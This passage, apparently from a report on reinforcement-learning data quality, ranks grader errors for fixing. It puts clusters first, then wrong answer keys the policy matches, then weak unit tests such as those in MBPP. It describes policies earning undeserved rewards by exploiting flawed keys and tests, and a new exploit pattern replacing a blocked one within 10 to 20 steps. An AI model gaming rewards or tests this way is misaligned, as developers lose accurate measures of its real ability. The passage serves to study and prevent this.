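Clusters should be fixed first because they can teach a behavior and one correction may fix hundreds of problems. Among clusters, those with high exposure on hard problems are the most urgent. Fixing only the worst one may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had spread first in two earlier runs, another pattern took its place, delayed by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

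The next priority is isolated mistakes in small data sets used for many epochs. The most urgent of these are wrong answer keys that the policy sometimes matches, especially on problems where it seldom gives the right answer. Automatic label correction may help if it starts before the policy has memorized the wrong answers. A wrong key can wait if the policy never matches it, or if it is in a very large data set that the policy passes through only once.

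The remaining isolated mistakes are still worth fixing when resources allow, because they waste training problems and lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers. Fixing the mistakes may also take less work than it seems. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 MBPP exercises would remove about half of the undeserved rewards, although for some of those exercises the errors were in the extended tests.

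Isolated mistakes also distort measured reward, as the weak tests did in Zhang's experiment. A developer who compared two data sets by training reward could easily choose the one with the weaker tests.

New clusters are also harder to notice when there are already many unrelated mistakes. Detecting a 1-percentage-point rise in the error rate takes about five times as many regraded responses when 15 percent of rewarded responses are already wrong as when 2 percent are. Some mistakes an auditor has classed as isolated may also belong to an unrecognized cluster, because 60 failed transfers are compatible with a transfer rate of almost 5 percent.
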